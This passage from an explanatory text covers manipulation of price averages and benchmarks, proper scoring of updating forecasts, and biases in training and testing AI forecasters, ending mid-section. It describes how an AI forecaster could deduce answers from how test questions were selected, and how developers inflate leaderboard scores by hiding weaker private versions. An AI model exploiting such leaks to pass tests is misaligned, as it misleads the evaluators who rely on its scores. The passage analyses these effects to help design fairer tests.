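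The difference grows with the length of the window. Over 400 blocks, the repeated push costs $48.5 million, four times as much as before, while a single push to $401 costs $18.1 million, only 2.2 times as much. For large values of *r*, the formula is close to *y* × √*r*, so the cost rises with the square root of the price. Müller and colleagues calculate that each further increase in the price becomes cheaper once the price has tripled. Over a short window, repeated small pushes are still cheaper than a single large one. With ten blocks, they cost $1.2 million, compared with $1.6 million for one push to $11.

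Mackinga and colleagues also found a much cheaper attack. Nearly all of the manipulator's loss comes from other traders bringing the price back. If she can choose the transactions in two consecutive blocks, she can raise the price at the end of the first and reverse her trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can respond. She still needs a lot of money for the trade, but she gets almost all of it back. In August 2022, ChainSecurity estimated that after Ethereum's upcoming change to how it assigns blocks, someone with 0.15% of the network's stake, worth about $35 million, would get two consecutive blocks about every 62 days.

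A geometric mean protects much better against a single enormous price. To double a geometric mean of 100 blocks by changing one price, a manipulator would have to multiply that price by 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. The exchange Uniswap switched to geometric means in its third version. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* that raising Uniswap's usual 30-minute average by 20% by manipulating one block would require multiplying the price in that block by more than 700 billion. In one of the main pools for trading ether, Ethereum's currency, this would have required about $710 billion.

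Distorting two blocks instead of one would have reduced the cost to $978 million, and distorting more would have reduced it further. Adams and colleagues, who worked for Uniswap's developer, therefore suggested limiting how much the recorded price can change from one block to the next. With a limit of about 2.5 times, a manipulator would have to control at least 30 blocks to raise the average by 20%. They also suggested researching medians, because a manipulator would have to control more than half the blocks in the window to distort one.

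Müller and colleagues compared means and medians of prices taken from several pools at the same moment. When pools are weighted by size, a small distortion of the mean can cost up to twice as much as the same distortion of the median, because the manipulator has to move all the pools instead of about half of them. The mean is fragile against large distortions, because one enormous price in a single pool can move it a long way, just as one enormous price at a single moment can move an average over time.

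The grain agency's forecasts can't go above 100%, which rules out the most extreme version of this attack. But the grain prices its AI system uses have no upper limit, so the system should cap or ignore implausible prices before averaging them.

### The 4pm currency fix

Investment funds value their foreign assets at the "4pm fix", a set of exchange rates based on trading in London around that time. In 2013, allegations emerged that major banks had been colluding to rig it. On 15 February 2015, the fix's operator lengthened the trading window used to calculate it from one minute to five. The calculation samples one trade per second from each trading platform and takes the midpoint between the median purchase price and the median sale price.

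In *Fixing the Fix?*, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018) examined the effects using records that identified the traders. When they added outlying trades to a simulated series of prices, the five-minute fix moved half as far as the one-minute fix. But both moved by less than one basis point, probably because the medians already ignored most of the distortion. A median easily filters out a few outliers, but it would be less effective against a bank that bought steadily throughout the window.

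The longer window also made the fix more representative of the rest of the day's prices. Sharp reversals around 4 p.m. disappeared from 2015 onward, but they had been declining since 2012, and the dealers that regulators later fined had also cut their trading by a fifth. Exposing the manipulation may therefore have helped as much as the new window did, and the same could be true of Polymarket.

The change raised costs for honest traders. A fund that wants to trade at the fix now has to spread its orders over five minutes, and the price it gets may differ from the fix, which is a median of sampled trades. Evans and colleagues found that this gap became two to five times as large for the main currencies. After the change, the difference between buying and selling prices also widened, and traders offered to buy and sell less at each price. According to FX Markets' *Wider fix window raised costs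 for buy side*, NewChange FX estimated that the cost of trading at the fix rose by a third on average and by up to 60% in some currency pairs. The reforms of early 2015 also introduced explicit charges for these trades, so the window may not explain the whole increase.

A long window can also give other traders a new way to profit. If a bank splits a large order into equal pieces and buys one every few seconds, anyone who notices the pattern can buy ahead of it. FX Markets' *WM/Reuters window is more open to exploitation* reports that Pragma Securities, a trading firm, thought that for this reason the five-minute window had made the fix easier to exploit.

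People still disagree about how long the window should be. The Full FX's *Want Change at the Fix?* describes a later consultation in which the overall response was that five minutes was "about right", but about a third of respondents considered it too short. Asset managers worried that a longer window would make the fix even harder to match. The length of the window may matter more than the type of average. *Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate* describes a model by Oomen and Muhle-Karbe that calculated three currency benchmarks over one, five and 20 minutes, and the results depended mostly on the window's length.

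### Jane Street and the Indian index

Even a half-hour average may not deter a trader with enough at stake. In July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's securities markets. It accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. Payouts on these options depended on the index's closing value, which was based on average share prices in the last half-hour of trading. One alleged method was "extended marking the close", or trading heavily late in the day to move the closing value. SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore, roughly $570 million.

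Jane Street denies manipulating the index and has appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. It told the tribunal that investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It has also accused SEBI of changing its case, and wants records of orders and of who was on the other side of its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street to SAT*, 2026). SEBI replies that it has disclosed everything it has relied on so far. The tribunal heard arguments about these records on 21 October 2026 and postponed its decision on them (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). It had not yet ruled on whether there was any manipulation.

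As in the VIX dispute, a firm that trades both shares and options can have legitimate reasons for large orders near the close. But if SEBI is right, the case shows that a window's length alone is a poor guide to how well it deters manipulation. That depends on the cost of moving the average compared with the value of the contracts tied to it.

### Whose trades should count

*Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) treats a benchmark like the 4pm fix as an estimate of an asset's fair value, based on trades by people who may profit from distorting it. According to Evans and colleagues' summary, the benchmark's designer has to choose between making it resistant to manipulation and making it accurate. A rule that gives little weight to suspicious kinds of trades also loses information from honest trades of the same kind. The problem is worse in thin markets, where there are fewer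 honest trades to outweigh the manipulator's.

Duffie and Dworczak work out the best weights for different kinds of markets. They also identify the only weighted average that resists a certain form of collusion among traders, and their results provide a theoretical basis for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). One advantage of a VWAP is that splitting an order doesn't change its effect on the average. If every trade had the same weight, a manipulator could dominate the average by splitting an order for 1,000 tonnes of grain into 1,000 orders for one tonne.

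Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion in a different model, where the manipulator is a large trader who holds both an asset and contracts that depend on its price. Volume weights encourage her to manipulate, partly because they give her trades a greater effect on the index, while equal weights discourage her. The choice of weights therefore depends on whether the greater danger is one large order or many small ones.

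Averaging forecasts raises a similar problem, even though forecasts have no trading volume. If the grain agency averaged every forecast it received, an AI system that submitted 100 forecasts in one day would count far more than a system that submitted one. Weighting each forecast by how long it remained the system's latest would prevent this.

### The cost of delay

An institution that uses a longer window takes longer to notice a real change. Suppose again that a neighbouring country bans grain exports, and the honest forecast jumps from 55% to 80% and stays there. The agency releases the grain as soon as its average reaches 60%. The table shows how many forecasts at the new level it takes to reach that threshold after this jump and after a smaller one, to 62%.

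| Rule | After a jump to 80% | After a jump to 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Latest forecast | 1 day | 1 day |
| Five-day mean | 1 day | 4 days |
| 30-day mean | 6 days | 22 days |
| 30-day median | 15 days | 16 days |

The median treats one forecast of 80% much like one of 60%, which makes it resistant to manipulation but also slow to respond after the large jump. *Ormer* (2024) shows the same problem with real prices. Its test replayed a manipulation of five consecutive prices, using a window of 12. The false prices had no effect on the median because they made up less than half the window. But of the methods tested, only a faster variant of the median both resisted the attack and kept up with the latest market price.

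For forecasts that change a little every day, the cost of a longer window is easier to calculate. If the honest forecast follows a random walk with a typical daily change of *s* points, the average of the last *n* days typically differs from today's forecast by

*s* × √((*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / 6*n*).

With *s* = 2, this is 2.2 points for a five-day mean and 6.2 points for a 30-day mean. Lengthening the window from five days to 30 therefore makes manipulation six times as expensive when each point costs *c*, but it also makes the agency's number 2.8 times as inaccurate. That may be acceptable for a slow-moving risk like a poor harvest, but it would be a bad choice for the flood scheme in Adamawa State, which relied on a forecast of the river's flow within five days.

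Averaging several readings also helps when a signal contains random errors, because some of them cancel out. A market price may be slightly too high at one moment and too low at the next, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. But an honest forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knew the day before, so mixing in yesterday's forecast mostly adds old information. An agency worried about random errors can instead ask the AI system the same question ten times on the same day and average the answers. This avoids the delay but doesn't protect against a false report that affects all ten answers.

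To avoid delay, the agency might add an emergency exception to the 30-day mean and release the grain at once if any forecast reaches 80%. After the export ban, it would then act on the first day instead of the sixth. But the miller could now get a release by raising one forecast from 55% to 80%, which would cost 25*c* instead of 150*c*, and could choose the cheapest day to do it. The agency should therefore have someone confirm the export ban, perhaps with just a telephone call, before it uses the exception.

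## Scoring forecasts over time: early resolution, waiting and impatience

The grain agency also needs to score the AI system that supplies its forecasts, perhaps to choose between developers or to pay one of them for accuracy. A system that updates every day for a month makes 30 forecasts of the same shortage, and the agency must combine their scores into one. Some ways of combining them reward a developer for exaggerating its forecasts, even if nobody involved cares whether the grain leaves the warehouse.

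### Three ways to score a changing forecast

The simplest method is to score only the final forecast. The developer then gains nothing by being right early and can wait until day 30, when there is more news to read and more forecasts to copy. If the developer waits, the agency has the least time left to use the best forecast.

Metaculus moved away from this kind of incentive when it began averaging scores over time. The announcement, Metaculus' *New scoring system*, said the change rewarded early predictions "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It also listed as a disadvantage that a last-minute forecast now has very little effect on the score. For a while Metaculus gave a 50% bonus for a person's final forecast, but it dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022, partly to encourage accuracy over a question's whole life.

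Another method, which Metaculus calls a "spot" score, is to score only the forecast standing at one set time. The forecaster does her research before that time and has no reason to update afterward. This suits an institution that will act once, on a known date.

The remaining method is to average the scores over the question's life. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that is open for five days and then *resolves* as yes, meaning that the platform records yes as the answer. A forecaster enters on day two with 40%, moves to 70% on day three, does nothing on day four and moves to 80% on day five. On a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100, she scores 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68 on the five days, for an average of 27. Day four counts because a forecast stands until she changes it. Day one counts as zero, so anyone who expects a positive score should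 enter as early as possible.

Averaging scores over time encourages people to enter early, but it doesn't encourage them to think for themselves. Metaculus also awards "peer" scores, which compare each forecaster with everyone else on the question. Copying the crowd is a good way to earn them. Sempere and Lawsen proved that someone who copies the average forecast never does worse than the average forecaster on the Brier score, where lower is better. For example, if two people forecast 40% and 80%, a copier reports 60%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.16 and the other two average 0.20. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.36 and the others average 0.40. One of the paper's authors, who ranked in Metaculus's top 50, thought that copying the crowd on every question could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months. Copiers also tend not to update their forecasts, which makes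 the crowd slower to respond to news.

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying. It can combine this *hidden period* with *coverage*, the share of a question's life during which a person had an active forecast. If the hidden period counts for half of the coverage, someone who waits to see the crowd's forecast can't get more than 50% coverage. Under the tournament rules Metaculus used until March 2024, halving a person's coverage halved the number that determined their prize.

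Since then, prizes in new tournaments have been proportional to the square of a forecaster's total peer score. This rewards people for starting early, because they earn nothing while they have no forecast. It also rewards gambling, because a guaranteed total of 10 earns 100 units of prize money, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. Metaculus considers the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, since luck then matters less.

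### When the average stops too soon

Averaging can make a proper score improper if the question can end early. Suppose a strike has a 20% chance of closing a port today and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of closing it tomorrow. The true probability that the port closes within two days is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. A forecaster reports a probability *r* today and, if the port is still open, makes a new forecast tomorrow.

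Suppose the platform averages her Brier scores over the days the question was actually open. If the port closes today, today's forecast determines her whole score. Otherwise, it determines half. Its expected contribution is

0.2 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.16 × ½(1 − *r*)² + 0.64 × ½*r*² = 0.28(1 − *r*)² + 0.32*r*²,

which is lowest when *r* = 0.28/0.6, or about 47%. By reporting 47% instead of 36%, she improves her expected score for the two days from 0.220 to 0.213.

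Each day's Brier score is still proper. The weights cause the problem, because today's forecast counts twice as much if the port closes today, and in that case the answer is always yes.

The platform can fix this by dividing her total by the planned two days, even if the question lasts only one. Today's forecast then always has a weight of one half. Its expected contribution becomes 0.18(1 − *r*)² + 0.32*r*², which is lowest at *r* = 0.18/0.5 = 36%. The table compares this with the other rules.

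| Scoring rule | Best report on day one |
|---|---|
| Last forecast before the answer is known | 100% |
| Day-one forecast only | 36% |
| Average over the days actually open | 47% |
| Total divided by the planned two days | 36% |

The first row is so extreme because today's forecast is her last only if the port closes today. If the port stays open, she can replace the forecast tomorrow without penalty.

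Questions that stay open longer allow much larger distortions. Suppose a grain shortage has the same chance of beginning on each of the agency's 30 days if it hasn't begun already, and the true probability for the whole month is 55%. If the agency averages the scores only until the shortage begins, the developer's best report on the first day is about 86%. That report would release the grain immediately under the any-day rule with a 60% cutoff, even though nobody paid the developer to exaggerate. If the agency instead asked whether the month would pass without a shortage, the true probability would be 45%, but the same scoring rule would make 14% the developer's best first report.

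Metaculus prevents this by giving forecasters a score of zero for each day between a question's early resolution and its scheduled close. Its FAQ uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only as yes, so without the correction people could profit by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The correction can also leave someone who was confident and right with a surprisingly small score. The platform can weight days unequally, as long as it chooses the weights in advance. For example, an agency that values early warning could count the first ten days double.

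### The proof for Good Judgment Open

The scoring rule that Sempere and Lawsen criticised at Good Judgment Open averaged Brier scores over the time a question was actually open. In their proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. The forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and zero afterward. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her entire score. If it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it. Leaving out the later weeks, where her forecast of zero is correct, her expected score is

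0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = 0.1/0.1346, or 74%.

This is the port calculation with different numbers. In both cases, the best report is the expected weight on yes divided by the total expected weight. The distortion is larger here because the early forecast counts 26 times as much if the event happens, instead of twice as much. It grows further for questions that could end after a day but might last for years. For a belief of 1% on a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give a best report of 99.86%. This seems to be a slip, because their method gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

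The rule mattered beyond the website because Good Judgment recruited superforecasters from the top 2% of the site's users. The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, but that the other participants had voted to keep the rule. The private platform that its superforecasters used had a proper scoring rule.

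The evidence that the rule changed what people reported is slight. Sempere and Lawsen thought the crowd's forecast started much too high on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, which is broadly what the rule encouraged. But they doubted that anyone did this deliberately, and a single question can't separate the effect of the rule from an ordinary mistake.

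Sempere and Lawsen recommended the correction that Metaculus already used. Metaculus calls this correction "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the error. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule since 2021.

### Forecasters who don't want to wait

Correct weights don't ensure honest forecasts if forecasters care when they get their reward. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell about a question on antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. A yes could earn him a lot of points soon, but a no would probably take five years to resolve, and he wrote that he wouldn't care about his predictions by then.

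Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what such a person should report. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three series by one match to nil, so she can win it in the second match or the third. Let *p* be the true probability that she wins the series and *a* the probability that she wins it in the second match. The forecaster receives her reward as soon as the result is certain, and a reward after the second match is worth 1 + *r* times as much to her as the same reward after the third. Under the Brier score, her best report is

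*G* = (*p* + *ar*) / (1 + *ar*).

If she is perfectly patient, *r* is zero and she reports *p*. Otherwise, she reports too much.

Suppose the port has a 20% chance of closing this year and, failing that, a 20% chance next year, so *p* is 0.36 and *a* is 0.2. If getting a reward a year sooner makes it worth 10% more, the best report is 0.38/1.02, or 37.3%. If it makes the reward worth twice as much, the best report is 0.56/1.2, or about 47%. This is the same as when the platform averaged over the days the question was actually open, because doubling the value of an early reward has the same effect as doubling its weight in the score.

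Hoga and Lehmann also study forecasts of when something will happen, using a version of the Brier score for dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technical breakthrough is equally likely at any time in the next ten years. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, her best forecast puts a 62% chance on the first five years instead of 50%. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

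Impatience can also lower forecasts. Alice's opponent, Bob, can lose the series in the second match but can't win it until the third, so an impatient forecaster understates his chances. If an event could either happen early or become impossible early, whether impatience raises or lowers the forecast depends on which is more likely to come first.

### The test on Metaculus

Metaculus awards points soon after it knows the answer, so its correction for early resolution doesn't remove this incentive. Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 yes-or-no Metaculus questions by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve early only if the event happened, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. The analysis covered 202 people who had made at least 80 forecasts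 on each type, spread over at least 40 questions of that type.

When these people forecast 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time, and events that could occur early happened 17.1% of the time. The gap was larger for more likely events. According to the fitted model, when an event that could occur early had a 70% chance of happening, people gave it an average forecast of 79%.

The two types of question differ in other ways. Elections, for example, accounted for 25% of the forecasts on questions with fixed dates but only 3% of the others. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance 80 topics and tags. They also compared each person's forecasts on one type with the same person's forecasts on the other, in case the two types attracted different people. The result changed little with either control, or when they used only the first or last forecast each person made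 on a question.

The result is probably less certain than its tiny p-values suggest. Even with only one forecast kept per person per question, there were 56,081 forecasts on at most 1,573 questions, or about 36 people per question on average. The analysis treats each person as separate evidence, but a few surprising events could have moved many people's results in the same direction.

Impatience is also hard to distinguish from a tendency to expect dramatic events too soon. Hoga and Lehmann tried to separate the two using 197 questions that could resolve early only as no, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should make these forecasts too low, and they were lower than those for fixed-date events, though the pattern was less clear. A tendency to expect events too soon wouldn't obviously explain this. But most of the questions were about competitions, where people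 may make different mistakes than they do about wars and technology.

The size of the gap between 23.2% and 17.1% is another reason to doubt that impatience explains all of it. If it did, forecasters would have had to value points for an early yes about 46% more than points at the deadline, even though the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their data understate what a purely self-interested forecaster would do, because people like to be honest and may not understand the scoring. Even so, few people are that impatient over four months, so a habit of expecting change too soon probably explains part of the gap.

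Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. A platform could increase later rewards to offset impatience, but it would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. It could correct the forecasts afterward, but it would have to know how much each person had exaggerated. It could offer no rewards, but forecasters would have less reason to be accurate, and those who called an event early would still gain a reputation for it. Hoga and Lehmann prefer the fourth remedy, which is to ask about a fixed date and pay on that date, whatever has happened in the meantime. The grain agency can easily do this by paying the developer on day 30. For a forecast about 2050, though, the payment may be too far away to motivate anyone.

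### What AI systems learn from resolved questions

The choice of training data can produce the same exaggeration in an AI system, even without any impatience for points. Suppose that on Monday a developer collects 100 two-day questions like the one about the port, and on Tuesday collects another 100. On Tuesday night, the developer trains a system on every question that has resolved. By then, 36 of Monday's questions have resolved yes and 64 have resolved no. Of Tuesday's questions, 20 have resolved yes and the other 80 are still open.

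The training set therefore contains 56 yeses and 64 noes, and a system trained on it with the Brier score will learn to answer 56/120, or about 47%, when such a question opens. Nobody was impatient and the score was proper. **The early yeses count double because the late answers to Tuesday's questions are missing.**

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect in human forecasts. Of 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024, only 35 had a scheduled end after that date. All 35 resolved as yes, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, which made honest forecasts look too low. The solution is to leave out every question whose scheduled end is still in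 the future, even if its answer is already known. Hoga and Lehmann did this before running their own test.

When a developer tests a system on old questions, the system may also be able to exploit how the questions were selected. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer must be no, because a yes wouldn't be available yet. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

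Even the smaller share, 3.8% of the questions, could matter. If a system answered those questions perfectly instead of scoring 0.25 on them, its average Brier score would improve by 0.0095, more than half of the 0.017-point lead that superforecasters once held over AI systems on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues showed that the clues exist but not that AI systems used them, and they say they have no proof that removing the flaws would lower the published results.

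Developers still rely heavily on resolved questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting agent on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on about 50,000 examples and 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three language models on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. When questions are selected by the date they resolved, a question scheduled to end in 2030 can be included if the event has already happened, but not if it could still happen. The resulting bias depends on how many such questions a collection contains, so it could be negligible in some collections and serious in others.

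Writing new questions from old news articles introduces a similar bias, because journalists report what happened more often than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set by using shortcuts in the questions.

Fixed resolution dates avoid most of these problems. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench questions drawn from datasets resolve after set periods, such as 7, 30 or 90 days. ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, which can stay open much longer. It scores forecasts on unresolved market questions against the market's own forecast instead of leaving those questions out. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, a system can then get an excellent score by looking up the market price.

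A simulated world allows a cleaner test, because researchers can replay it from the same starting point and count how often an event happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses replays of a stored game and selects its questions about rare events before drawing any particular outcome. Keeping only the cases where a rare event happened would have rewarded systems that overstated its probability. It is still uncertain whether skill in a simulated world carries over to the real one.

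### How developers reward AI forecasters

Some developers now train systems to update their forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them with forecasts at several dates before the event resolved. The model searched for news available on each date and received a separate Brier score for each forecast. The paper added these scores instead of averaging them, so an early forecast didn't gain weight when a question ended early. It proved that this total rewards honest forecasts if the training data don't leak the answers. But adding the scores can't correct a question set that contains too many questions that resolved yes early.

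They also found that the training procedure can undermine a proper score. In a common method called GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the group's scores. Under the Brier score, if the model's forecasts for the port cluster around the true 36%, their scores vary more when the port closes than when it stays open. Dividing by the spread therefore gives closures too little weight. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training pushes the forecast toward 24%, and this target falls further as the forecast falls.

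In their experiments, dividing by the spread made Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. This effect is therefore better established in AI systems than the effect of impatience. A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers could easily miss it.

Impatience would affect an AI system if its developer discounted later rewards, as is common in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Suppose the grain agency's system forecasts on day one and receives its reward when a shortage begins, or on day 30 if none does, with the reward discounted by 1% for each day of delay. With the same steady risk as before, its best report rises from 55% to about 59%. This is a prediction from Hoga and Lehmann's argument, not an observed effect. Ye and colleagues used the reward for each date immediately in training, without discounting it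 for the months until the real event.

Live training could cause a stronger version of the problem. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent that learned from real outcomes over eight consecutive days. If some questions in such a system can resolve early, the first answers will include too many yeses. A developer who stops training before the other answers arrive has in effect discounted them to zero. This problem does not arise if every question resolves on a fixed date within the training period.

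Paleka and colleagues warn that AI systems can find human forecasts in their training data or search results and copy them. If people overestimate the probability of events that can happen early, a system that copies their forecasts will do the same. This too is only an expectation, because nobody seems to have repeated Hoga and Lehmann's comparison with AI forecasters.

AI forecasting tournaments mostly avoid rewarding impatience because they don't require bots to wait or update. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes the main contest for bots, which offers $50,000 in prizes every four months. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Because the comparisons between bots and professionals use spot scores and all the questions resolve within the season, a bot has little reason to inflate the chance of an early event. But the contest measures how well a bot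 forecasts once, while the grain agency needs a system that responds sensibly to 30 days of news.

Bots also compete in tournaments designed for people, where answering every question helps them. Metaculus reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 participants who answered more than 75% of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

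One Metaculus contest open to bots, the Market Pulse tournament, requires them to update their forecasts continuously. The grain agency could run a similar test before it hires a developer. It should ask every system for a forecast each day, give each day a weight chosen in advance, and wait until day 30 to announce any scores, even if the shortage begins on day three.

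## Best-of-many scores and repeated tests of AI models

A developer who wants the grain agency's contract can test ten versions of its forecasting system and show the agency only the best result. The agency may think the developer ran only one test, but the score it receives is the maximum of ten. None of the scores is false, and the developer hasn't tampered with the test. But another attempt can raise the maximum and never lower it, whereas it could lower a mean or a median. The any-day rule, under which a single forecast of 60% releases the grain, has the same weakness.

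### How much the best score exaggerates

Suppose all ten versions are equally good and would answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly in the long run. The agency gives each version its own random set of 100 questions, so luck makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 77%, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. If the agency considers only systems that score at least 75%, a single version has about a 16% chance of qualifying, but the chance that at least one of the ten qualifies is about 83%.

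The exaggeration is smaller if the scores are correlated, as they will be when similar systems take the same test and miss the same questions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). The table gives the expected exaggeration in standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Versions tested | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
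|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports this kind of correlation in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Across 20 random two-way splits of the hidden test data, the scores of the 50 best entries mostly rose or fell together. Correlated scores can still be inaccurate. If the agency happens to choose 100 easy questions, all ten versions may score above 75%, and the developer won't even need to pick the best.

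Versions can also differ in quality, in which case picking the one with the best score is partly worthwhile. Suppose the versions' true scores and the test's random errors both have a standard deviation of ten points. The best of ten results will be about 22 points above the average version, and half of that lead will reflect a real difference in quality. The other half comes from random error and will tend to disappear when the agency tests the chosen version again on new questions.

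### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

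In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and audited 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for vision models. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers acknowledged that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

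In March 2025, they also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model as an experiment. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then tried two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. **A developer who can hide the lower score gets to keep the lucky noise.**

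The size of the effect is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The identical copies' scores allow a rough estimate of the gain from luck. Their confidence intervals extended about 21 points in each direction, so the standard deviation was roughly 11 points if these were the usual 95% intervals. The best of ten identical models would gain about 17 points from luck, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. More votes would reduce both figures. Luck therefore probably adds much less than 100 points, but even 17 points can move a model up several places.

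LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote. If the old votes still count, the bias shrinks only gradually. For example, if 3,000 votes inflate a model's score by 11 points and 2,000 new votes are unbiased, the combined score is still about 6.6 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once.

Private testing also lets developers see what users ask, an advantage that fresh votes can't remove. When Singh and colleagues increased their own submissions from one version to three, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%. LMArena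 replied that this didn't show a similar gain on the leaderboard itself, because the benchmark had only 500 fixed questions and used an AI judge.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It considered private testing useful for finding the model people like best. Singh and colleagues thought some developers didn't know private testing was available. They recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time.

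The version of a model that a developer tests may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update their rules.

The current rules of Arena (formerly LMArena), in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026. If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. A developer that wants a score before releasing a model generally must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, so a developer cannot quit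 while its score is unusually high or hide a disappointing result.

Developers can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions and don't require Arena to discard the votes it collected before release. They therefore deal with the exaggeration partly by labelling and diluting it, but they don't prevent the selection that causes it.

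### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is for contests in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see how they score against a fixed set of hidden answers. Even if participants report every result, they can gradually learn which predictions match the hidden answers and end up with a model that does well only on that test.

The Ladder reveals less. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and does the following for each entry:

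1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare this with the best error rate published so far.
3. If the new error rate is lower by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

The table shows five entries by one team, with a margin of one point.

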